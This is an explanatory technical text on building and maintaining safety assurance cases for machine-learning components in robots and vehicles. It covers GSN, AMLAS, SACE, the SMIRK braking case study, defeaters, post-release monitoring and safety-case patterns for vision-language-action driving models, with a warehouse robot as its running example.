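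Tesla began work on an update to the detection software the day after it reported the fatal crash to the regulator in June 2024. Tesla concluded from its analysis that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. The company has also said that a newer method, which uses the camera sensor's direct count of photons, eliminates the effect of glare. In March, NHTSA did not know when Tesla had introduced this method or which cars had it.

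Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* reports that the engineering analysis covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles and that this step typically precedes a recall. It also says that NHTSA "found" that the system fails to warn drivers, but NHTSA's own document says only that the available data "raise concerns". Nine crashes don't give a failure rate, because calculating one would require the distance driven in poor visibility. There may also have been more crashes, since NHTSA believes that gaps in Tesla's data could have led to under-reporting.

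In July 2026, NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asked Tesla for much of the missing evidence. It asks how long the system takes to recognise an obstruction after it comes into view, and how long it then takes to warn the driver. It also asks for the numbers of correct alarms, false alarms and missed conditions, the thresholds used, and any trade-offs Tesla observed when reducing false braking.

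NHTSA also asks why Tesla changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime in 2024, and whether Tesla studied how this affected drivers' ability to take over. It requests everything connected with an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to the limits of a camera-only system. Judging by its title, the document seems to argue for a second type of sensor, but the letter doesn't give its conclusions.

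Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026. By 5 December, there were no reports that the inquiry had led to a recall or that NHTSA had closed it.

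## Building the assurance case and keeping it valid

By this stage, the warehouse robot's builder might have a certificate for the laser scanner, a hazard table, 3,000 test encounters, a proof about braking and a runtime monitor. None of these shows on its own that the robot is safe enough, so an assurance case connects them in an argument that an outsider can follow and challenge.

### Goal Structuring Notation

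Engineers often draw the argument in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a standard set of shapes and arrows. The main claim is at the top, and narrower claims below support it. The team keeps dividing these claims until evidence can support each one directly.

| Element | Shape | Content | Warehouse example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Rectangle | A claim that is either true or false | The robot stops before it reaches a person |
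| Strategy | Parallelogram | The way a claim divides into smaller ones | Argue separately for each sensor |
| Context | Rounded rectangle | The conditions to which a claim applies | In the aisles, at up to 1.5 m/s |
| Assumption | Oval marked A | Something the argument relies on without proving it | Nobody runs towards the robot |
| Justification | Oval marked J | The reason for a choice | Why the stopping function needs PL d |
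| Solution | Circle | A reference to evidence | The report on the stopping tests |

One kind of arrow means "supported by" and another means "in the context of". A diamond under a goal marks it as undeveloped, so readers can see where the argument is unfinished.

The case doesn't apply outside its stated context, for example if someone drives the robot into the snowy yard. If a worker runs towards the robot in an aisle, the case still applies, but one of its assumptions is false, so its conclusion may be false too.

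Teams can reuse argument patterns, which are GSN diagrams with blanks for the details of a particular system. Paterson and colleagues warn that reusing an argument where it doesn't fit can be dangerous. GSN doesn't prevent this, because an arrow can connect a sound test result to a claim that the result doesn't support.

### The six stages of AMLAS

AMLAS, short for Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems, is a method from the University of York for building the part of the case that concerns a learned component. Each stage has its own activities, documents and argument pattern:

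| Stage | Takes in | Produces | Argues that |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | The system's safety requirements and descriptions of the system, its surroundings and the component | Safety requirements for the component | The component meets these requirements in the stated environment |
| 2. Requirements | The component's safety requirements | Measurable requirements for performance and robustness | The measurable requirements preserve the intent of the original ones |
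| 3. Data | The measurable requirements | Data requirements, three data sets and checks on them | The data are sufficient |
| 4. Learning | Development data and internal test data | A model, a log of decisions and test results | The model and the way the team developed it are suitable |
| 5. Verification | The model and the withheld verification data | Independent test results and, where possible, proofs | The model meets its requirements on new data |
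| 6. Deployment | The model and a description of the real hardware and system | A log of assumptions and integration test results | The requirements still hold in the finished system |

Paterson and colleagues illustrate the stages with a detector for stop signs. In stage 1, the team decides how many missed signs per 1,000 miles are acceptable, for example by comparison with a careful human driver. It then considers how many signs the car passes, how many images it takes of each and how far away it must start to brake. The team therefore requires the detector to find a stop sign in 95% of the images taken within 80 metres of it, report a non-existent sign in less than 1% of images, and place signs within 1.2 metres of their true position.

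Stage 2 replaces these with a mean average precision of at least 0.90, which must hold across the conditions listed earlier, from fog to damaged signs. This is the weakest step in the example, because a detector that finds 90% of stop signs with no false alarms, and never finds the rest, scores about 0.90. It would meet the new requirement but miss twice as many signs as the old one allows. However, the method requires the team to show that the threshold satisfies all three original requirements, so a team that follows it should notice the problem.

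Stage 3 produces the data sets described earlier, which include German images and synthetic rain. In stage 4, the team takes an existing YOLO detector and trains many candidates, starting from a model trained for an autonomous truck. From those that meet the requirements, it chooses the one that best balances misses and false alarms, and records why.

The team deliberately includes more hard cases in the stage 5 data than the robot would normally meet, such as partly hidden signs in fog and low light. It also adds artificial fog until the detector no longer meets its requirement. If real fog stays below that level, the team can argue that the detector is robust to it.

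In stage 6, the team finds that the car's computer needs a lighter software library, which stores the model's parameters less precisely. The model in the car therefore differs slightly from the one that passed the tests, so the team has to repeat them on the car's hardware.

Teams usually go through the stages more than once. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025), which adapts AMLAS to models that learn by trial and error, describes how a team may have to return to its data if a requirement is not met in stage 5.

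### Placing the component within the whole robot

AMLAS assumes that someone has already identified the right safety requirements for the component. Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, describe how to identify safety requirements for a whole robot or vehicle. Version 1.1, from July 2026, mainly revises the verification stage of the 2022 original.

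SACE's top claim is that the system is sufficiently safe throughout its operational life. The argument then divides into operation within the stated conditions and operation outside them. For the warehouse robot, these would be operation in the aisles and in the yard, respectively.

Within the stated conditions, the team identifies hazardous scenarios and writes a "safe operating concept", a set of requirements and limits that prevent harm. One such limit might be the 0.43 m/s at the end of a rack. The team then derives requirements for each level of the design, where it has to show that the design meets them and that any dangerous failures it could introduce are under control. SACE stops at the subsystems, and AMLAS covers any component based on machine learning.

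The guidance also explains how detailed the description of the surroundings has to be. For an office delivery robot, listing "walls" and "doors" isn't enough, because a laser sensor may not detect translucent ones. "People" is too coarse for the warehouse robot if its detector finds standing workers more reliably than kneeling ones.

SACE assumes that "sufficiently safe" has already been defined, and it doesn't cover the added risks of several robots working together. Its activities also end before the robot goes into use, although its top claim covers the robot's whole life, so the builder needs a separate plan for keeping the case valid in operation.

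### SMIRK, a complete public case

In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) published a complete safety case for the learned part of SMIRK, an emergency braking system. They believe it was the first full use of AMLAS by people who hadn't developed the method. SMIRK is early work and exists only in a driving simulator, but its code, data and safety argument are public, so anyone can check them.

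SMIRK's radar scans for objects ahead. If a collision is less than four seconds away, the system passes the latest camera image to a small YOLO detector. If the detector reports a pedestrian, a safeguard checks whether the image resembles the training data, and a set of rules checks whether the result is physically plausible. If both checks pass, the car brakes at full force. The operating domain is deliberately simple: an empty rural road on a clear day, a speed of up to 70 km/h and at most one pedestrian, who must be upright.

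The team identified two hazards, missing a pedestrian and braking hard for something else. It judged that the driver could still brake for a missed pedestrian but could do nothing about needless emergency braking. So when the safeguard rejects an image, SMIRK doesn't brake and leaves control to the driver.

#### Requirements and results

Independent testers ran the detector on 208,884 new images, with and without the safeguard:

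| Written requirement | Detector alone | With safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Correct detections in at least 93% of images within 80 m | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Misses in at most 7% of images within 50 m | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections in at most 0.1% of images within 80 m | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| More than one miss in at most 1% of five-image sequences within 80 m | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The largest position error was 12.8 centimetres, well within the 50 allowed. SMIRK fails the written requirement in the last row, although Borg and colleagues conclude that it meets all its requirements. The written requirement allows 1% of sequences to contain more than one miss, but the test report uses a limit of 3%. With the safeguard, SMIRK's rate is more than twice the written limit.

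The images came from 4,928 simulated scenarios with pedestrians and 100 with simple shapes such as cubes and cones. The team used different pedestrian figures for training, internal testing and verification, which prevents near-duplicates. But the simulator offered only eight suitable figures, so the verification images show three people: a woman in business clothes, a child and a male construction worker.

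#### What the safeguard rejected

The safeguard is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. It reconstructs unfamiliar images badly, so a large error suggests that the image is unlike the training data. The safeguard reduced false detections within 80 metres from 330 to 23. Without it, the detector would have failed the false-detection requirement.

The safeguard also increased the number of images with a missed pedestrian within 50 metres from 165 to 2,927. The published results for each group show that 2,546 of the 2,762 additional misses were images of the construction worker. The three training figures all wore casual or business clothes, and the safeguard worked as designed when it rejected a person who looked unfamiliar.

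The image counts may understate the consequences, because SMIRK ignores an object for the rest of the encounter once the safeguard has rejected it. A single rejected image can therefore prevent the car from braking at all. The warehouse robot should instead slow down or stop when it encounters an unfamiliar image.

#### Tests of the whole system

The team also tested SMIRK as a whole in 25 simulated scenarios with pedestrians, chosen from 2,430 combinations so that every pair of settings occurred. SMIRK braked at the first opportunity in all of them, including four with the construction worker, but still hit the pedestrian in two. Both collisions count as passes because the test required only that SMIRK start to brake.

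In one collision, a pedestrian 20 metres away ran towards a car travelling at 16 m/s, and the car was still doing 15.99 m/s when it hit them. The gap would have taken about a second to close, long enough for hard braking to slow the car considerably, so an assessor should ask why it hardly slowed.

SMIRK never braked for the simple shapes, but all of them had the same simplified radar signature, and Borg and colleagues acknowledge that more realistic signatures might have changed the results. Tests with these shapes also give little evidence of how SMIRK would react to an animal or a roadside sign. The team warns that nobody should ever use SMIRK in a real vehicle. The safety case is most useful as a worked example of how the 34 documents that AMLAS requires fit together.

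#### Work since SMIRK

Later work has tried to connect single-image results more closely with harm. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) describes an aircraft system that must detect a runway sign in time to stop. The system confirms the sign if enough of 12 images give positive detections, in any order. The designers derived the number 12 from the time available and the detector's output rate. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* builds its case on the template from *The missing link*, which connects runs of missed detections to a crash.

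Others have applied the methods to different systems. Paterson and colleagues list a wildfire alert system with a full AMLAS argument and a system that recommends treatment for sepsis. Farrell and colleagues describe an underwater robot that follows pipes. Engineers used GSN for this robot, together with tests and proofs of the networks that interpret its sonar. Farrell and colleagues still call the assurance of autonomous systems unresolved.

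### A fragment for the warehouse robot

Suppose the warehouse robot's scanner is always active, and the camera can trigger a stop but never cancel one. Part of the safety case might then read:

- Goal 1: In the aisles of this warehouse, the robot's stopping function fails dangerously less than once in a million hours.
  - Context: The robot drives at up to 1.5 m/s, or 0.43 m/s at the end of a rack, and has 20 encounters an hour.
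  - Assumption: People approach the robot at no more than 1.6 m/s.
  - Strategy: Argue separately for the scanner and the vision layer.
- Goal 2: The scanner stops the robot in time for anyone who enters its field, which reaches 5.3 metres ahead.
  - Evidence: The scanner's PL d certificate, failure data for the controller and brakes, stopping tests with a full load, and tests showing that the planner can't cancel a stop.
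- Goal 3: The vision layer gives extra protection against hazards above the scanner's plane and creates no new hazards.
  - Evidence: 3,000 independent encounters without a miss, tests of abrupt stops with a load, and measurements of how quickly the monitor detects a blocked or frozen camera.

The weakest link is between Goal 2 and Goal 1, because not everyone in danger enters the scanner's field. A worker on a platform beside the aisle might reach out above the scanner's plane, where only the camera can detect the arm.

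Suppose this happens in one encounter in 1,000. The 3,000 clean encounters support a miss rate of at most one in 1,000, even if they included enough reaching arms to apply to this case. The rate of dangerous failures could then be as high as

20 × 0.001 × 0.001 = 2 × 10⁻⁵ per hour,

which is 20 times the limit in Goal 1. More camera tests of this size won't close the gap. The builder could add a certified sensor that covers the space above the scanner's plane, lower the speed or keep people off the platform while the robot passes. Until then, the diagram should show a separate, undeveloped goal for people above the plane, and Goal 1 remains unproved.

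### Recording doubts and judging confidence

A defeater is a specific reason why part of the argument might be wrong. It can concern the claim, the evidence or the reasoning that connects them:

| Doubt about | Example | Possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| The claim | The robot may hit an arm above the scanner's plane | Add a sensor that covers this space |
| The evidence | The labellers may have overlooked the same workers as the detector | Compare the labels with position tags worn by staff |
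| The reasoning | Only 30 workers took part, so the 3,000 encounters may not be independent | Recalculate with the effective sample size, or test with more workers |

The team records each doubt, or defeater, and its answer in the case. If the team can't answer a doubt, it has to narrow the claim, change the robot or have a named person accept the remaining risk. In the Fraunhofer calculation that combined nine frames, the worker tying a shoe was a defeater for the assumption of independence.

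Assurance 2.0, developed by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, makes the search for defeaters central. The goal is an "indefeasible" case, meaning that the team has investigated doubts so thoroughly that no credible new information would change the decision. The method also limits the argument to a few standard kinds of step, such as dividing a claim into parts or replacing it with one that is easier to measure, and the team has to justify every step.

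Another part of the method asks whether evidence can distinguish a true claim from a false one. A simple measure is

strength of evidence = P(evidence if the claim is true) ÷ P(evidence if the claim is false).

If the detector misses one person in 10,000, it has a 74% chance of getting through 3,000 encounters without a miss. If it misses one in 1,000, the chance is 5%. A clean result is therefore about 15 times as likely with the better detector. But if none of the 3,000 encounters involved a kneeling worker, the result would be equally likely whether or not the detector can recognise one, so the test provides no evidence about kneeling workers, however many images it contains.

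Small doubts also add up. If a conclusion depends on five steps and an assessor is 95% confident in each, their confidence that all five are right could be as low as 75%, or about 77% if the doubts are independent. These percentages are judgments, not measurements, so they are more useful for finding the weakest step than for stating how safe the robot is.

Someone outside the development team should do at least part of this checking. For SMIRK, one company led model development and engineers from another led verification. Reviewers from the partner organisations also inspected the requirements in detail, but the difference between the 1% and 3% limits remained. Reviewers therefore need to compare the original requirements with the test results instead of relying on the summary.

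In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) propose a more formal arrangement. Developers would build the case with dedicated software, and a government body or accredited third party would check that the evidence is authentic and that the safeguards still work. A registry would store the approved versions so that auditors could trace later changes.

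### Do safety cases invite confirmation bias?

In September 2006, a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Its recently completed safety case had not identified the danger. Charles Haddon-Cave, a lawyer who led the official review, reported in 2009 that many of those involved had treated the safety case as paperwork because they assumed the aircraft was safe anyway, having flown successfully for more than 30 years. About 40% of the hazards in the safety case were still "open" and another 30% were "unclassified".

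Nancy Leveson, a safety researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, says that engineers who have to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that supports this conclusion and overlook evidence against it. She argues that they should instead look for ways the system could be unsafe. She has also pointed out that there is little research on whether safety cases work.

Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but rename them "risk cases" and make them shorter, easier to understand and less dependent on outside contractors. Supporters of Assurance 2.0 reply to Leveson that recording defeaters builds the search for contrary evidence into the case. Checklists and other forms of approval are also open to bias, since the people who complete them may want the product to pass. A written argument at least gives critics specific statements to check, as the SMIRK case does.

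These replies show that a safety case can be a good tool for critics, but not that it will be used as one. A builder under pressure to deliver may record only the defeaters that are easy to answer. It helps to decide before a test which results would keep the robot out of service, and to give reviewers the authority to enforce that decision. Leveson's point about the lack of research still stands, and a well-argued case does not replace data on how often robots hurt people.

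### Keeping the case valid after release

Paterson and colleagues distinguish two kinds of monitoring after release. Online monitoring checks whether the component still meets its requirements during operation, while offline monitoring checks whether those requirements are still the right ones. For example, use of a system that helps doctors diagnose prostate cancer revealed that it could correctly report cancer but mark too little of the affected tissue. Nobody had identified this hazard during design, so the team re-examined its original hazard analysis.

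The links in an assurance case help the builder to find out which evidence a change affects:

| Change | What no longer holds | What to redo | What the builder can keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers sometimes run at 2.5 m/s | The assumption about approach speed | Separation distance, scanner field, speed limits and stopping tests | The scanner's certificate and the detector's recorded test results |
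| The robot moves to another warehouse | The description of the site and the mix of encounters | Hazard analysis, braking tests on the new floor, tests with local workers and monitor thresholds | The scanner's certificate and the formula for the separation distance |
| Developers retrain the detector | Test results for the old version | Verification, comparison with the old version, monitor tests and tests on the robot's computer | The evidence for the scanner and most of the hazard analysis |

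#### Field data that contradict the case

If a person approaches at 2.5 m/s, the separation distance needed at the robot's full speed increases from about 5.3 to 7.1 metres. The scanner described earlier reaches only 6.25 metres, so the builder would have to enlarge its field and also reduce the robot's top speed to about 1.3 m/s.

Data from the scanner can also test the claim about the camera, but someone has to review the recordings because the scanner can't distinguish a person from a pallet. Suppose that in the first 1,000 hours, or 20,000 encounters, the scanner stops the robot for 40 people whom the detector missed. The claimed maximum was one miss in 1,000 encounters, or about 20 in that time. If the encounters are independent, chance is very unlikely to explain the difference. The team should withdraw the claim and look for a common cause, such as new freezer suits or workers kneeling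 to read floor-level labels.

#### A new site

A site change can affect the robot's braking as well as its camera. If the new floor is smoother, the robot may no longer brake at the 1.0 m/s² used to calculate the scanner's field, which would make that calculation wrong. The scanner's certificate remains valid for the device, but it doesn't cover whether the field is long enough on this floor.

For the camera, the team should start with the conditions that differ most between the old and new sites, such as lamps, clothing and shelf height. Results from the old site can guide this choice, but they can't show how often the detector misses people at the new site.

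#### A retrained model

The builder can run a retrained detector on recordings of the old encounters and compare its output with the old version's for each encounter. This reveals any negative flips, such as people the old version found but the new one misses.

The old recordings no longer count as independent evidence if the developers used them to train or adjust the new version. A new claim of at most one miss in 1,000 then needs another 3,000 encounters without a miss. A monitor that checks the detector's internal features also needs new thresholds, because retraining changes those features.

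A builder that rents access to another company's model may not know when that model changes. Lee and colleagues point out that suppliers can update such models outside the system owner's control, so the model in use may no longer be the one described in the safety case. The robot should therefore run a fixed version, and the contract should prevent the supplier from replacing it until the builder has repeated the affected tests.

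### Cases for vision-language-action models

AMLAS was written for conventional supervised models, which learn from labelled examples, not for generative ones. Unlike a person detector, a vision-language-action model can follow a dangerous instruction, such as a command to reverse while someone is standing behind the vehicle.

*Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) proposes two GSN patterns, one for arguing that the system rejects dangerous instructions and one for arguing that it accepts safe ones. The second is necessary because a car that rejected every instruction would never reach its destination.

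The researchers applied the patterns to SimLingo, a camera-only driving model that runs in the CARLA simulator. They analysed what could happen if the car followed a dangerous instruction in each of nine situations, including crossings, lane changes, overtaking and reversing. They also extended the usual hazard analysis to cover safe instructions and their expected results. The argument then divides by situation, because the same instruction can be safe on an empty road and dangerous at a crossing.

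The patterns leave much of the argument undeveloped. Yu and colleagues plan to extend them to cover ambiguous and hostile instructions, contradictions between inputs, uncertainty, explanations of the car's decisions and ethical choices in traffic. They also want to try the approach on other models and in more varied traffic.

The gap in perception affects the existing patterns too. The model can refuse an instruction to reverse into a child behind the car only if it detects the child. The SimLingo case includes a goal that the system processes camera information properly, but the two patterns develop only the argument about instructions. Evidence that the model refuses dangerous instructions when the hazard is obvious doesn't show that it will refuse them when the hazard is hard to see.

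If the warehouse robot used such a model, the argument for the scanner could stay the same as long as the model couldn't cancel a stop. The builder would have to rewrite the argument for the vision layer, because there would be no list of detected people to check. The builder could instead claim that the robot refuses or interrupts an instruction such as "bring the blue box" when a worker is in the way. To support this, testers would have to vary the instruction as well as the lighting and the worker's posture and clothing, and count the encounters in which the robot kept moving.
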